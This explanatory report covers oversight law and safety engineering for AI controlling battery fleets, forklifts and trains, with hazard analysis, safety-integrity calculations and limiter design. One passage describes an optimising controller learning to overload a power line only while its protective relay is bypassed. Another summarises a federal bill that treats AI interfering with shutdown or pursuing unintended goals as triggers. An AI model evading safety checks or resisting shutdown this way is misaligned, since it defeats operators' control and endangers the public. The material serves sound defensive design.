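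The Ohio bill exempts AI that can only prepare work for people or carry out decisions that a person has already made. If an operator clicks "approve" on 200 settings at a time, the company could claim that a person made all of those decisions, and so avoid the duty to have a policy. The exemption seems sensible for an AI that really does wait for approval, but it also encourages companies to get formal approval even if nobody checks the proposals.

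California considered going further with an earlier bill, SB 833, which would have required state agencies to set up human oversight if they use AI to run critical infrastructure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). The bill passed the Senate 37–0 but stalled in the Assembly, and CalMatters' *SB 833* shows that a committee held it again on 13 August 2026.

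State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 1011 in February 2026 as his second attempt, this time aimed at energy companies. Under the May version, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1011* (2026), the state's utility regulator would have had until 1 January 2028 to set standards for AI at electricity and gas companies. The standards would have required human review and approval of any AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material effect on operations. The regulator could also have banned any model it found would harm safe, affordable or reliable service.

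The battery AI would almost certainly have needed approval under SB 1011. The wording is less clear about whether a person would have approved the AI system once, before it went into use, or each of its decisions. The committee's analysis suggests that the regulator might have to decide case by case, which seems right because the time available varies so much between actions.

Trade unions sponsored the bill, partly to protect utility jobs. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to cover outage-management and power-plant control systems that utilities have used for decades. The objection is reasonable as a complaint about paperwork but weaker as a point about safety, because an old program that controls 1,000 MW also needs limits.

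SB 1011 did not become law. It passed three committees, but on 28 May 2026 the Senate moved it to the inactive file at McNerney's own request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). It never had a floor vote or reached the governor, and it lapsed at the end of August, the legislature's deadline for passing bills. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier, but those were in a different bill.

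Representative Ted Lieu's federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require large AI suppliers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The text of 13 July 2026 would cover companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, for systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. A utility that only uses such a model would generally not be covered.

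The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order the supplier to act after certain incidents. These include interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended AI behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and an AI pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure. A supplier that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

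Such a switch would protect a grid operator but also create a new hazard, because an incident at another company could lead to an order that removes the model a utility depends on. The supplier would have to notify users as soon as practicable, but the bill guarantees no advance warning, and an appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order. When writing the general shutdown rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, along with milder steps such as moving to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The utility would still need its own fallback controller, which Montana's original bill would have required it to plan for and test.

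### The European Union's rules

European law regulates AI more by its purpose than by its level of authority. The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, logs and human oversight. The people overseeing these systems must be able to stop them safely, and the Act mentions the danger of relying on AI automatically.

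These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI inside certain products already covered by their own EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the Act, systems already on the market generally come under the high-risk duties only after a significant change in design. A utility that installs an AI controller before December 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for some time.

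The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. Under Recital 7, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, the term depends on the provider's intended purpose. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function.

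A battery dispatcher sold to increase trading income therefore probably falls outside the high-risk class. A second AI that watched the power lines and disconnected batteries to prevent an overload would probably fall inside it, even though the dispatcher could do far more damage. This makes some sense, because the strictest rules should apply to whatever the grid relies on for safety. But it works only if the dispatcher has separate protection, which classifying it as low-risk does not provide.

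The provider should not rely on the recital alone, because a recital helps courts interpret the binding definition but does not replace it. The Act's 2024 definition also covered components whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, which could describe a dispatcher with weak limits.

Forklifts come under a different law, the EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour, according to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*. The same applies to such systems built into a machine. A forklift that kept learning to recognise pedestrians, and braked for them, would need this assessment, but one that used machine learning only to choose the shortest route to a pallet probably would not. The rule's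 treatment of a pedestrian detector that stops learning before sale is less certain, because its behaviour came from training but no longer evolves.

The July amendment also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap between the Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission is to add AI requirements to that regulation instead. The AI Act similarly leaves trains mostly to railway law, which is to adopt equivalent requirements eventually.

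*AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital-rights group EDRi, calls the machinery change serious on the grounds that harms from AI do not fit neatly into product-safety categories. That concern seems stronger for privacy or discrimination than for a forklift hitting someone, which machinery law exists to prevent. Manufacturers have a more immediate problem. EUROGIP, a French body that follows European workplace safety, notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, although its essential health and safety requirements still apply in full. Until the new requirements arrive, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act where these address the same issues.

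## Finding the hazards and calculating how reliable the protection must be

Once a company has decided what its AI may control, engineers must work out how the AI could do harm with that authority, then calculate how reliable the protection against each kind of harm must be. The calculation is short, but an AI controller undermines some of its assumptions.

### Asking what each command could do

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that starts from the commands a controller gives. Many older methods start from the parts that might break. They suit an AI controller badly because it can give a harmful command while every part is working. The main STPA manual is Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018).

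*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides STPA into four steps. First, engineers define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and machines command which others. Third, they go through the commands to look for unsafe ones. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about.

In the third step, engineers ask whether harm could follow in any of four ways:

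- The controller gives the command.
- It fails to give the command.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It ends the command too soon or holds it too long.

Few commands are dangerous in all conditions, so the analysis has to include the context. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* uses the example of an operator commanding a train's doors to open while the train is moving. The context has two variables, whether the train is moving and whether it is lined up with a platform, so there are four combinations to check. Opening the doors is normally safe in only one.

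The battery AI's control structure is fairly simple. A person approves the daily plan, the AI sends settings to the electronics of 200 batteries, and meters report line loading, frequency and stored energy. The losses to prevent include a blackout and a fire under an overheated line. Three of the AI's commands could cause them in these ways:

| Command | Given in the wrong conditions | Not given when needed | Badly timed | Ended too soon or held too long |
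|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | The 40 batteries on the shared line discharge when it is nearly full, and overload it | The batteries sit idle in the evening peak, and supply falls short | The batteries start only after the power station they replace has shut down | Too short: supply drops before another source is ready. Too long: the batteries are empty by evening |
| Charge | The batteries charge during a shortage and deepen it | The batteries reach the evening with too little energy | All 200 start in the same second when the price falls, adding 1,000 MW of demand | Too short: too little energy for the evening. Too long: charging runs into the evening peak |
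| Stop (go to zero output) | The fleet stops while discharging fully, and the grid loses 1,000 MW | The 40 batteries keep feeding an overloaded line | Charging batteries stop before discharging ones, leaving a surplus | Too short: the batteries restart while the line is still hot. Too long: they are unavailable in the next shortage |

The "stop" command has as many dangerous cases as the other two. If the fleet stopped suddenly at full discharge, the frequency would start falling at about 0.2 Hz per second. An emergency stop button that cut all 200 batteries at once would therefore itself be a hazard.

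The last step is to ask how each case could arise. The AI might overload the shared line because its meter reading is an hour old, because the overload is profitable, or because it relies on an old maintenance note that the limit is suspended. The command might also have been right when the AI sent it, but been delayed until after another line had tripped.

Engineers then write a constraint, such as "the 40 batteries must never push the line above its rating", and assign it to a device outside the AI. The constraint covers all of these causes and probably others that nobody thought of. This is the main reason to use STPA for AI, since engineers can rarely predict why a learned controller will make a mistake.

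STPA can still miss hazards, because engineers have to supply the lists of commands and contexts. The lists have to cover groups of batteries as well as single ones. For a language-model agent, they also have to cover everything its login and tools allow it to do.

An older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), starts from physical quantities. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a workshop in which specialists go through a plant section by section, combining quantities such as pressure with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". "Line loading, more" would lead them to the same overload, but also to causes that involve no command from the AI, such as the loss of a neighbouring line. Both methods are probably worth using.

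### From failure rates to safety levels

Suppose the hazard is an overload of the shared line, and a protective relay should trip the line before it sags into a tree. Each time the relay has to act is a demand, and the chance that it fails to act is its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sorts electronic safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a range of required reliability, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Engineers measure reliability differently depending on how often a safety function has to act, which is called a demand. Lundteigen puts the dividing line at an average of one demand a year.

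| SIL | Less than one demand a year: average PFD | One or more demands a year: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, although Lundteigen notes that many railway signalling functions meet it. Railways and machinery have their own standards, which follow the same pattern as the general standard. Lundteigen lists none for electricity grids, so a utility would have to use the general standard or borrow from another industry.

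A relay's self-tests find some faults immediately. The PFD depends mostly on the other dangerous faults, which would stop the relay from tripping but stay hidden until somebody tests it or an overload occurs. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate of λ per hour, and engineers test the relay every T hours, the chance of a fault in one interval is about λT. The fault is equally likely to arise at any time in the interval, so on average it has been there for half the interval when the test finds it. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore:

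PFDavg = λT/2

At a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, the relay develops a hidden fault about once in 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the PFD is 2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.009, just inside the SIL 2 band. Testing every six months would halve the PFD to 0.0044, while testing every two years would double it to 0.018, which is only SIL 1. The formula assumes that λT is small, that the test finds every hidden fault and that engineers repair faults at once.

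The formula also leaves out failures caused by mistakes in design or settings, such as a trip setting that is too high. A committee draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that engineers generally can't put a probability on such failures. It instead requires more rigorous design and checking at higher SILs. A company that meets all the requirements may claim the target failure rate. A SIL therefore reflects both the estimated reliability of the hardware and how carefully people did the work.

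### How much credit the AI gets

To find the PFD the relay needs, engineers have to estimate how often the AI will overload the line. Under IEC 61511, the standard for chemical plants and similar process industries, they may not assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a control system unless it was built and assessed as a safety system. The current edition dates from 2016, with an amendment in 2017 (IEC, 2026).

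The figure of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour comes from the table of safety integrity levels (SILs). A controller with a lower rate would be in the SIL 1 band, so anyone who claims such a rate is claiming the performance of a safety system. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the same logic and treats any controller with such a claim as safety-related. Some engineers dislike the rule, and the consultancy Kenexis reports hearing the same complaint about it at every meeting where a team does these calculations.

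A rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is 0.0876 per year, or about one every 11 years. If the utility will tolerate harm from this hazard once in 1,000 years, the relay may fail on at most 0.001 ÷ 0.0876, or about 0.011, of its demands. This limit is just inside the SIL 1 range. The relay with a PFD of 0.009 meets it, and harm would occur about once in 1,300 years.

Choosing a tolerable rate is uncomfortable because it means accepting that harm will sometimes happen. Norway's offshore industry often uses once in 10,000 years for the loss of a platform's main safety functions, according to Lundteigen. To meet that target, the relay would need a PFD of about 0.001, and testing it once a year would not be nearly enough.

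The calculation so far also assumes that only the AI overloads the line. A fuller method, layers of protection analysis (LOPA), adds up the demands from every cause of the same harm. If losing a neighbouring line also overloaded this one once every ten years, the relay would face about 0.188 demands a year, and its PFD would have to be below 0.0053. That limit requires SIL 2, and the utility could meet it by testing the relay every six months.

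A project team might also want to count the ordinary control system and the human operator as protection. In LOPA, the team can assume that the control system reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most, and only if that system did not cause the problem. The team therefore can't count on the AI to correct its own mistakes. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly to one demand in ten, or one in a hundred at best. An operator with a separate meter could help with a slowly overheating line, but not with a sudden frequency drop.

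The AI's failure rate is the most doubtful number in the calculation. The rule sets the lowest rate that engineers may assume, but the actual rate could easily be higher. The battery AI updates its settings 12 times an hour, so 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour means one dangerous update in 1.2 million. Few utilities could run enough tests to show that a new controller is this reliable.

### When the AI makes ten mistakes a year

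Suppose instead that 99.99% of the AI's updates are safe. The AI makes about 105,000 updates a year, so it would still cause about ten demands a year on the relay.

The PFD formula is unsuitable for ten demands a year, where it would give 0.001 divided by ten, or 0.0001, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The formula assumes that a test will usually find a hidden fault before the relay has to act. The yearly test finds about 96% of hidden faults in time when the AI causes only 0.0876 demands a year, but only about 10% when there are ten. Testing then makes little difference, and harm occurs almost as often as the relay develops a fault.

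Engineers call this high-demand mode, and they set a limit on the protection's failure rate rather than its PFD. If every dangerous fault leads to harm, then to keep harm to one event in 1,000 years, the protection can have at most 0.001 ÷ 8,760, or about 1.1×10⁻⁷, dangerous failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. The existing relay fails about 18 times too often, so harm would occur about once in 60 years.

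The relay's hardware meets the SIL 2 failure target when demands are rare but only the SIL 1 target when they are frequent. A supplier's "SIL 2" label therefore means little unless the buyer knows the demand mode and test interval behind it. The utility also can't choose the relay before the AI, because a worse AI can place demands on the relay often enough to move it from low-demand to high-demand mode.

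High-demand mode is normal in transport. A forklift driver may press the pedal to the floor many times an hour, and the speed limiter has to work every time. In *Safety Instrumented Systems*, Lundteigen (2026) explains that railway signalling has no separate control system, because a failure in normal operation can immediately make the railway unsafe. The whole signalling system therefore has to meet the safety requirements.

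The utility could buy a much better relay, but reducing the demands on the existing one might be cheaper. If a limiter blocked 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, the relay would have to stop only one overload from the AI every ten years. The limiter would then handle the frequent demands, so engineers would have to show that it was reliable enough.

### Mistakes that arrive at the worst time

All of these calculations assume that the AI's mistakes occur independently of the relay's condition. Bypasses, in which people deliberately disable a protection for a time, show why this assumption matters. Suppose maintenance crews bypass the relay for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours.

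If the AI's mistakes happen at random times, 1% of them will occur while the relay is bypassed. Hidden faults add another 0.9%, so the relay will fail on about 1.9% of its demands. This is already over the limit of 1.1%, and harm would occur about once in 600 years instead of once in 1,300.

An attacker who waits for the bypass can send every dangerous command during it. Someone who overloaded the line during four maintenance periods a year could cause harm four times a year, whatever the relay's PFD at other times.

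An optimising controller could learn the same timing without intending damage. If overloading the line is profitable and a trip ends the profit, training will teach the controller to avoid overloads while the relay works. During a bypass, an overload earns money without causing a trip. To learn the difference, the controller only needs a signal that goes with the bypass, such as a maintenance flag in its data or the fact that the last overload had no consequences. It could exploit a hidden fault in the same way, in which case the relay's PFD of 0.009 would also be too low.

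Overloads can also coincide with the bypass by accident. Crews might take a neighbouring line out of service for the same maintenance job, which puts more load on the shared line while its relay is off. Far more than 1% of overloads could then occur during the bypass, even with a conventional controller.

Standards cover some of this. The IEC draft requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, and Kenexis notes that IEC 61511 has also covered deliberate attacks since 2016. Lundteigen lists the more practical requirement that other measures must compensate whenever a safety function is out of service. For the batteries, that could mean taking the 40 on the shared line out of the AI's control until the relay is back in service.

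A sensible calculation would therefore separate random mistakes from deliberate or learned ones. The formulas are useful for random mistakes. For the others, engineers should assume that the dangerous command comes while the protection is off, and ask what else would stop it. If nothing would, lowering the average failure rate does not solve the problem.

### One cause, several failures

The obvious way to improve the protection is to add a second relay. If two relays each had a PFD of 0.009, failed independently, and could each trip the line alone, both would be out of action only about 0.01% of the time. That would put the protection at about the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

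But a common-cause failure could disable both relays. A technician may enter the same wrong setting in each, or a flawed software update may reach both on the same night. If one in ten hidden faults is shared in this way, the pair's PFD is about 0.001, ten times the figure calculated for independent faults. Most of the remaining risk comes from shared faults, so a third identical relay would reduce it very little.

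HSE's guidance recommends using different technologies, separating equipment physically and giving it independent power supplies and maintenance. On the shared line, one relay could measure current while a different type of sensor measured the metal's temperature. Both would still depend on the circuit breaker that disconnects the line. Lundteigen describes a similar compromise on oil platforms, where two shutdown systems may share a valve but each must have its own device to operate it. On many grids, if a breaker sticks, the neighbouring ones open instead, which disconnects more equipment.

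The AI's mistake and the relay's failure can also have the same cause. Suppose a database lists too high a capacity for the line. The AI uses this number to choose battery outputs, and an engineer uses it to set the relay. The AI then overloads the line, and the relay does not trip because the load is below its setting.

If 5% of the AI's overloads came from such errors, the relay's overall probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be about 0.058. Harm would occur about once in 200 years, even though the AI's rate of dangerous mistakes (0.0876 a year) and the PFD of the relay's hardware (0.009) had not changed. More frequent testing would not help unless the tester checked the setting against the real line.

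So before multiplying two failure probabilities, engineers should trace what the AI and the protection share, including meters, databases, networks, power supplies, suppliers and staff. Engineers usually have no good data on how often such shared causes occur, so the 5% and the one in ten above are assumptions. But they show that a small amount of sharing can affect reliability more than a large improvement in the relay.

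### Can AI be the protection?

So far the protection has been conventional, but a supplier might instead offer an AI that watches the power lines and disconnects batteries before an overload. Lundteigen interprets the current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, as not permitting AI in safety functions. One reason is that trained systems lack an explicit specification.

A technical report from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC TR 5469, suggests how this could change. India adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

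- Class I: engineers can develop and review the AI with existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap.
- Class III: there is no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

Parts of one product can be in different classes. A neural network's software libraries might be in Class I, while the trained model that runs on them is more likely to be in Class II or III.

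The report also has six usage levels based on what the AI does. The examples here are invented, except for the general idea behind Levels A2 and C.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | A camera system that brakes a forklift when it recognises a pedestrian |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | Software that looks for signs of faults in a relay |
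| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that makes automatic decisions | A language model that drafts a relay's trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A language model that helps to write a test plan |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The battery AI, whose mistakes make relays act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation and control | A price forecaster used only by the accounts department |

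An AI dispatcher fits Level C, because the report gives AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system as an example of that level. The supplier might argue for Level D on the grounds that the dispatcher has no safety function. But the calculation with ten demands a year supports Level C, since a worse dispatcher meant the same relay was no longer good enough.

At Level C, the report allows learning only during development, so a dispatcher that kept learning in service would not qualify. The report also offers no adequate methods for Class III technology at any level except D. A language-model agent that sent commands to the batteries would probably be in Class III today, which is another reason to let it only draft the plan. No utility has to follow this classification, which is only an example in a technical report.

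The next edition of IEC 61508 would make part of this scheme official. The draft covers Class I software, and Class II software if it meets a new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, although engineers can still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's listing for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

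The specification for Class II may take longer. Its third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The new edition could therefore appear before engineers have the full text they need to apply it to most trained models.

The case for using AI in a safety function is strongest when simpler devices cannot recognise the hazard. A conventional distance sensor can stop a forklift before it hits something, but it can't easily distinguish a person from a pallet. If the forklift brakes for every pallet, drivers will want to turn the sensor off. A learned detector could prevent injuries even if it missed some pedestrians, as long as nobody removed other protection because of it.

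The case for using AI to protect an overloaded power line is weak, because a relay already measures the right quantity and engineers can test it thoroughly. An AI that disconnected batteries would also add hazards, since a false alarm across the fleet could remove 1,000 MW from the grid. Anyone who installed one would have to repeat the STPA for its commands.

AI seems more useful for finding faults in the relay. If it detected half of the hidden faults as they arose, and engineers repaired them at once, the relay's PFD would fall from 0.009 to 0.0044. If the AI stopped working, the relay would be no less reliable than before. That would no longer be true if the utility used the lower PFD to justify testing the relay every two years instead of every year, because the protection would then depend on the AI.

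## Limiting how far and how fast the AI can act

A limiter acts earlier than a relay, which acts only once equipment has reached its limit. The limiter reduces the harm that one bad command can do and gives people and other devices more time to respond.

### Why a lower speed helps so much

A forklift keeps moving at full speed while the driver or computer reacts, and then slows down as it brakes. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, its stopping distance is:

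d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | While reacting | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.4 m | 1.9 m | 3.3 m |
| 20 km/h | 2.8 m | 7.7 m | 10.5 m |

Doubling a forklift's speed from 10 to 20 km/h roughly triples its stopping distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If someone steps out 5 metres ahead, the forklift stops with 1.7 metres to spare at 10 km/h. At 20 km/h, it travels more than half of the 5 metres before the brakes act and hits the person at about 17 km/h.

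A speed cap helps even if the AI driving a truck never notices a person in its path. The truck doesn't brake, but it hits the person with a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have had at twice the speed.

### A speed limit that depends on the distance left

A single speed cap suits a warehouse better than a railway, where a train has to go fast on open track and slowly near an obstruction. Train protection therefore calculates a permitted speed from the distance left. Ignoring reaction time and solving the braking formula for speed gives:

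v = √(2ad)

If a train can brake at 1 m/s², it may travel at up to 144 km/h when it is 800 metres from where it must stop, 72 km/h at 200 metres and 36 km/h at 50 metres. The onboard computer keeps recalculating this limit and brakes if the train exceeds it, whether a person or another computer is driving.

Brakes take time to act, so the real limit has to be lower. A two-second delay reduces the permitted speed at 200 metres from 72 to about 65 km/h. Engineers also allow for slopes, slippery rails and errors in the train's measured position. The computer usually warns a human driver a little below the limit, which keeps emergency braking rare.

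### Do speed limiters prevent crashes?

The largest American comparison of trucks with and without limiters found a rather uncertain benefit. *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012) covered 15,866 crashes in 20 truck fleets from 2007 to 2009. Reviewers who didn't know which fleets used limiters identified 2,372 crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe. These were crashes on fast highways, such as a truck running into the vehicle ahead.

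Fleets without limiters had 1.94 times as many of these crashes per truck as fleets with them. The 95% confidence interval was 1.07 to 3.49, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one. No more than seven fleets, with about 9% of the trucks, had no limiters.

Companies that fit limiters may also be more careful in other ways, which the study did not measure. Hanowski and colleagues respond that a careful company should have fewer crashes of every kind, but overall crash rates did not differ significantly. This is a good response to the concern about careful management, but it doesn't address differences in routes. The researchers had no mileage data, so they calculated crash rates per truck rather than by distance. If the trucks without limiters spent more time on fast highways, they would have had more high-speed crashes and perhaps fewer in towns and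 depots, which would produce much the same result.

There is better evidence that speed itself matters. Hanowski and colleagues cite an analysis of 97 studies, which suggested that cutting average traffic speed by 10% would reduce fatal crashes by about 34%. They also report that the crash rate of heavy trucks in Britain fell by 26% between 1993, when limiters became compulsory, and 2005, though British officials thought other changes may have contributed.

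Intelligent speed assistance is a newer kind of limiter that uses maps or cameras to find the local speed limit. Some versions only warn the driver, while others stop the vehicle accelerating. In *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) compared 270 city vehicles fitted with a version that blocks acceleration at 11 mph over the limit with 270 similar vehicles without it. When traffic left drivers room to speed, the share of time the equipped vehicles spent above that threshold fell from 3.17% to 1.14%. In the comparison vehicles, it rose from 3.13% to 3.43%.

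This is a stronger design than the truck study, because it followed the same vehicles before and after and had a matched comparison group. But it measured speeding, not crashes. Several claims about crashes are weaker than they look:

- Western Express, an American trucking company, reported 56% more miles per accident in the first year, according to CCJ's *U.S. fleets test emerging safety technology*. The company fitted collision-mitigation equipment at around the same time.
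- One carrier interviewed for IIHS's *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (2026) had 30% fewer preventable collisions, which its managers put down partly to less aggressive driving. There was no comparison group.
- Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, estimated that a system no driver could exceed would prevent 20% of injury accidents and 37% of fatal ones. This was a prediction for Britain, not an observed result.

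Limiters can also move a problem elsewhere. In a survey for *Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations*, a 2008 review for the US Transportation Research Board, 88% of respondents thought drivers with limiters probably made up time by going faster in zones with lower speed limits. That is only opinion, but some data from New York points the same way. In 130 vehicles with a history of speeding, time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49%, while milder speeding rose slightly.

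An AI that earns money by moving quickly will probably operate at the limit, as some human drivers do, but more consistently. It may stay there for hours, so engineers have to choose a limit that is safe for continuous operation, not just for an occasional minute.

### What the rules require

American regulators have decided not to require speed limiters on trucks. In 2016 the federal agencies responsible for trucking companies (FMCSA) and vehicle standards (NHTSA) proposed requiring them on vehicles over 26,000 pounds, and estimated that a 65 mph setting would save 63 to 214 lives a year. Their *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025) withdrew the proposal in July 2025.

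The agencies' main safety argument was that they could not estimate how many crashes the rule would prevent or cause. Slower trucks crash with less force, but cars might run into the back of them or take risks to overtake. Automatic emergency braking might also prevent some of the same crashes. The agencies also had legal objections, including that a national cap would undermine states that allow trucks to go faster. Companies can still use the limiters that new trucks already contain.

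Some states now focus on dangerous drivers instead. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that several passed laws in 2025 requiring limiters for repeat offenders. Illinois followed in June 2026 with a law for drivers who commit two offences in a year, according to *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers* (Miletich).

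The European Union has required speed assistance on new car models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024, under the regulation described in the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. But a manufacturer may choose a system that only warns the driver, and a driver can press the accelerator to override a system that controls speed. Stricter limits, controlled by satellite positioning, could arrive as early as 2030, according to Hughes (2026) in *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit*.

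### When the limit itself is wrong

A fixed truck limiter needs only the truck's speed. Speed assistance also needs the local limit, which it often gets wrong where the limit changes, when accuracy matters most. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) describes tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. The best car displayed the correct limit for 98% of the distance driven, but at only 90% of the places where the limit changed. The worst was correct for 91% of the distance and at 74% of the changes. Some readings were absurd, including 100 mph, which is not a legal limit anywhere in Britain. Thatcham thinks that errors like these lead drivers to switch the system off.

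New York had similar trouble where roads run side by side or one above another, and staff had to correct the map by hand.

The same weakness would affect a grid limiter that adjusts to the weather. A power line can carry more on a cold, windy day because the air cools the metal. Adjusting the limit would let the batteries earn more, but a stale forecast could leave it too high on a still afternoon. Measuring the limiter's accuracy over a whole year would hide such errors, much as measuring over distance made the cars look better than they were.

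One solution is to put a fixed ceiling above the variable limit. New York's devices had a maximum of 65 mph whatever the map showed. For a power line, weather data could lower the cap, or raise it up to a ceiling that engineers had checked. If the data stopped arriving, the limiter would use a low preset value.

### Limits for the battery fleet

Three kinds of limit are useful on a grid. An output cap restricts how much power a battery or group of batteries can deliver or absorb. A ramp-rate limit restricts how fast that power can change. A switching limit restricts how many times an hour the controller may open or close circuit breakers and similar equipment.

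The ramp rate matters most for the fleet's worst command, a switch from full discharge to full charge, which could take the grid to 49 Hz in about 2.4 seconds. That figure comes from the initial rate of change of frequency (RoCoF):

RoCoF = f₀ΔP/(2HS)

Here f₀ is the grid's normal frequency, ΔP is the power shortage, H is the inertia constant and S is the generators' combined rating. For a sudden 2,000 MW swing, the frequency changes by about 0.42 Hz per second.

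A limit of 100 MW a minute would stretch the same swing over 20 minutes, so the shortage would start small and the frequency would fall slowly at first. If the shortage grows at a steady rate r, the drop in frequency after t seconds is f₀rt²/(4HS). With no response, the frequency would still fall to 49 Hz, but after about 76 seconds instead of 2.4.

The extra time is valuable because the grid can respond. Generators' automatic controls act within seconds and could probably cover the first few hundred megawatts. Operators would then have several minutes to stop the swing or bring in other power stations. A ramp limit depends on this response, and if nobody is watching and the reserves run out, the 20 minutes only delay the blackout.

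The limit also makes the batteries slower to stop, which creates a problem much like a train's. Suppose the operator wants to keep some energy in reserve for the evening peak. A fleet discharging at 1,000 MW needs ten minutes to ramp down to zero, and it delivers another 83 megawatt-hours (MWh) on the way. To protect the reserve, the limiter has to start reducing output before the batteries reach it. With E megawatt-hours left above the reserve and a ramp rate of r megawatts per hour, the most the fleet may discharge is:

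P = √(2rE)

This is the train formula with power in place of speed and energy in place of distance. The fleet may discharge at 1,000 MW when it has 83 MWh left above the reserve, but at only about 500 MW when it has 21 MWh left.

Limits on the number of switching operations are cruder than ramp limits. They reduce wear on the equipment and stop a faulty controller from opening and closing the same breaker repeatedly. But a single operation at the wrong moment can black out a town, so capping the number of operations doesn't bound the harm as a ramp limit does. If the AI uses its last permitted operation to disconnect a line by mistake, a person still needs to be able to reconnect it.

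The fleet might have the following limits, each of which leaves something for other protections to deal with.

| Limit | Example setting | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each battery | 5 MW | All 200 batteries reversing at once |
| Rate of change of each battery | 0.5 MW a minute | The whole fleet reversing over 20 minutes |
| Combined output of the 40 batteries on the shared line | The line's spare capacity, up to a fixed ceiling | An overload after a neighbouring line trips |
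| Stored energy | The reserve for the evening peak | Selling the rest at a bad time |
| Switching operations | Two an hour | One badly chosen operation |

The shared line needs its own limit because a limit on the fleet's total would not prevent an overload there if other batteries offset the change. Software that simulates a command's effect before releasing it could catch similar combinations that engineers had not thought of.

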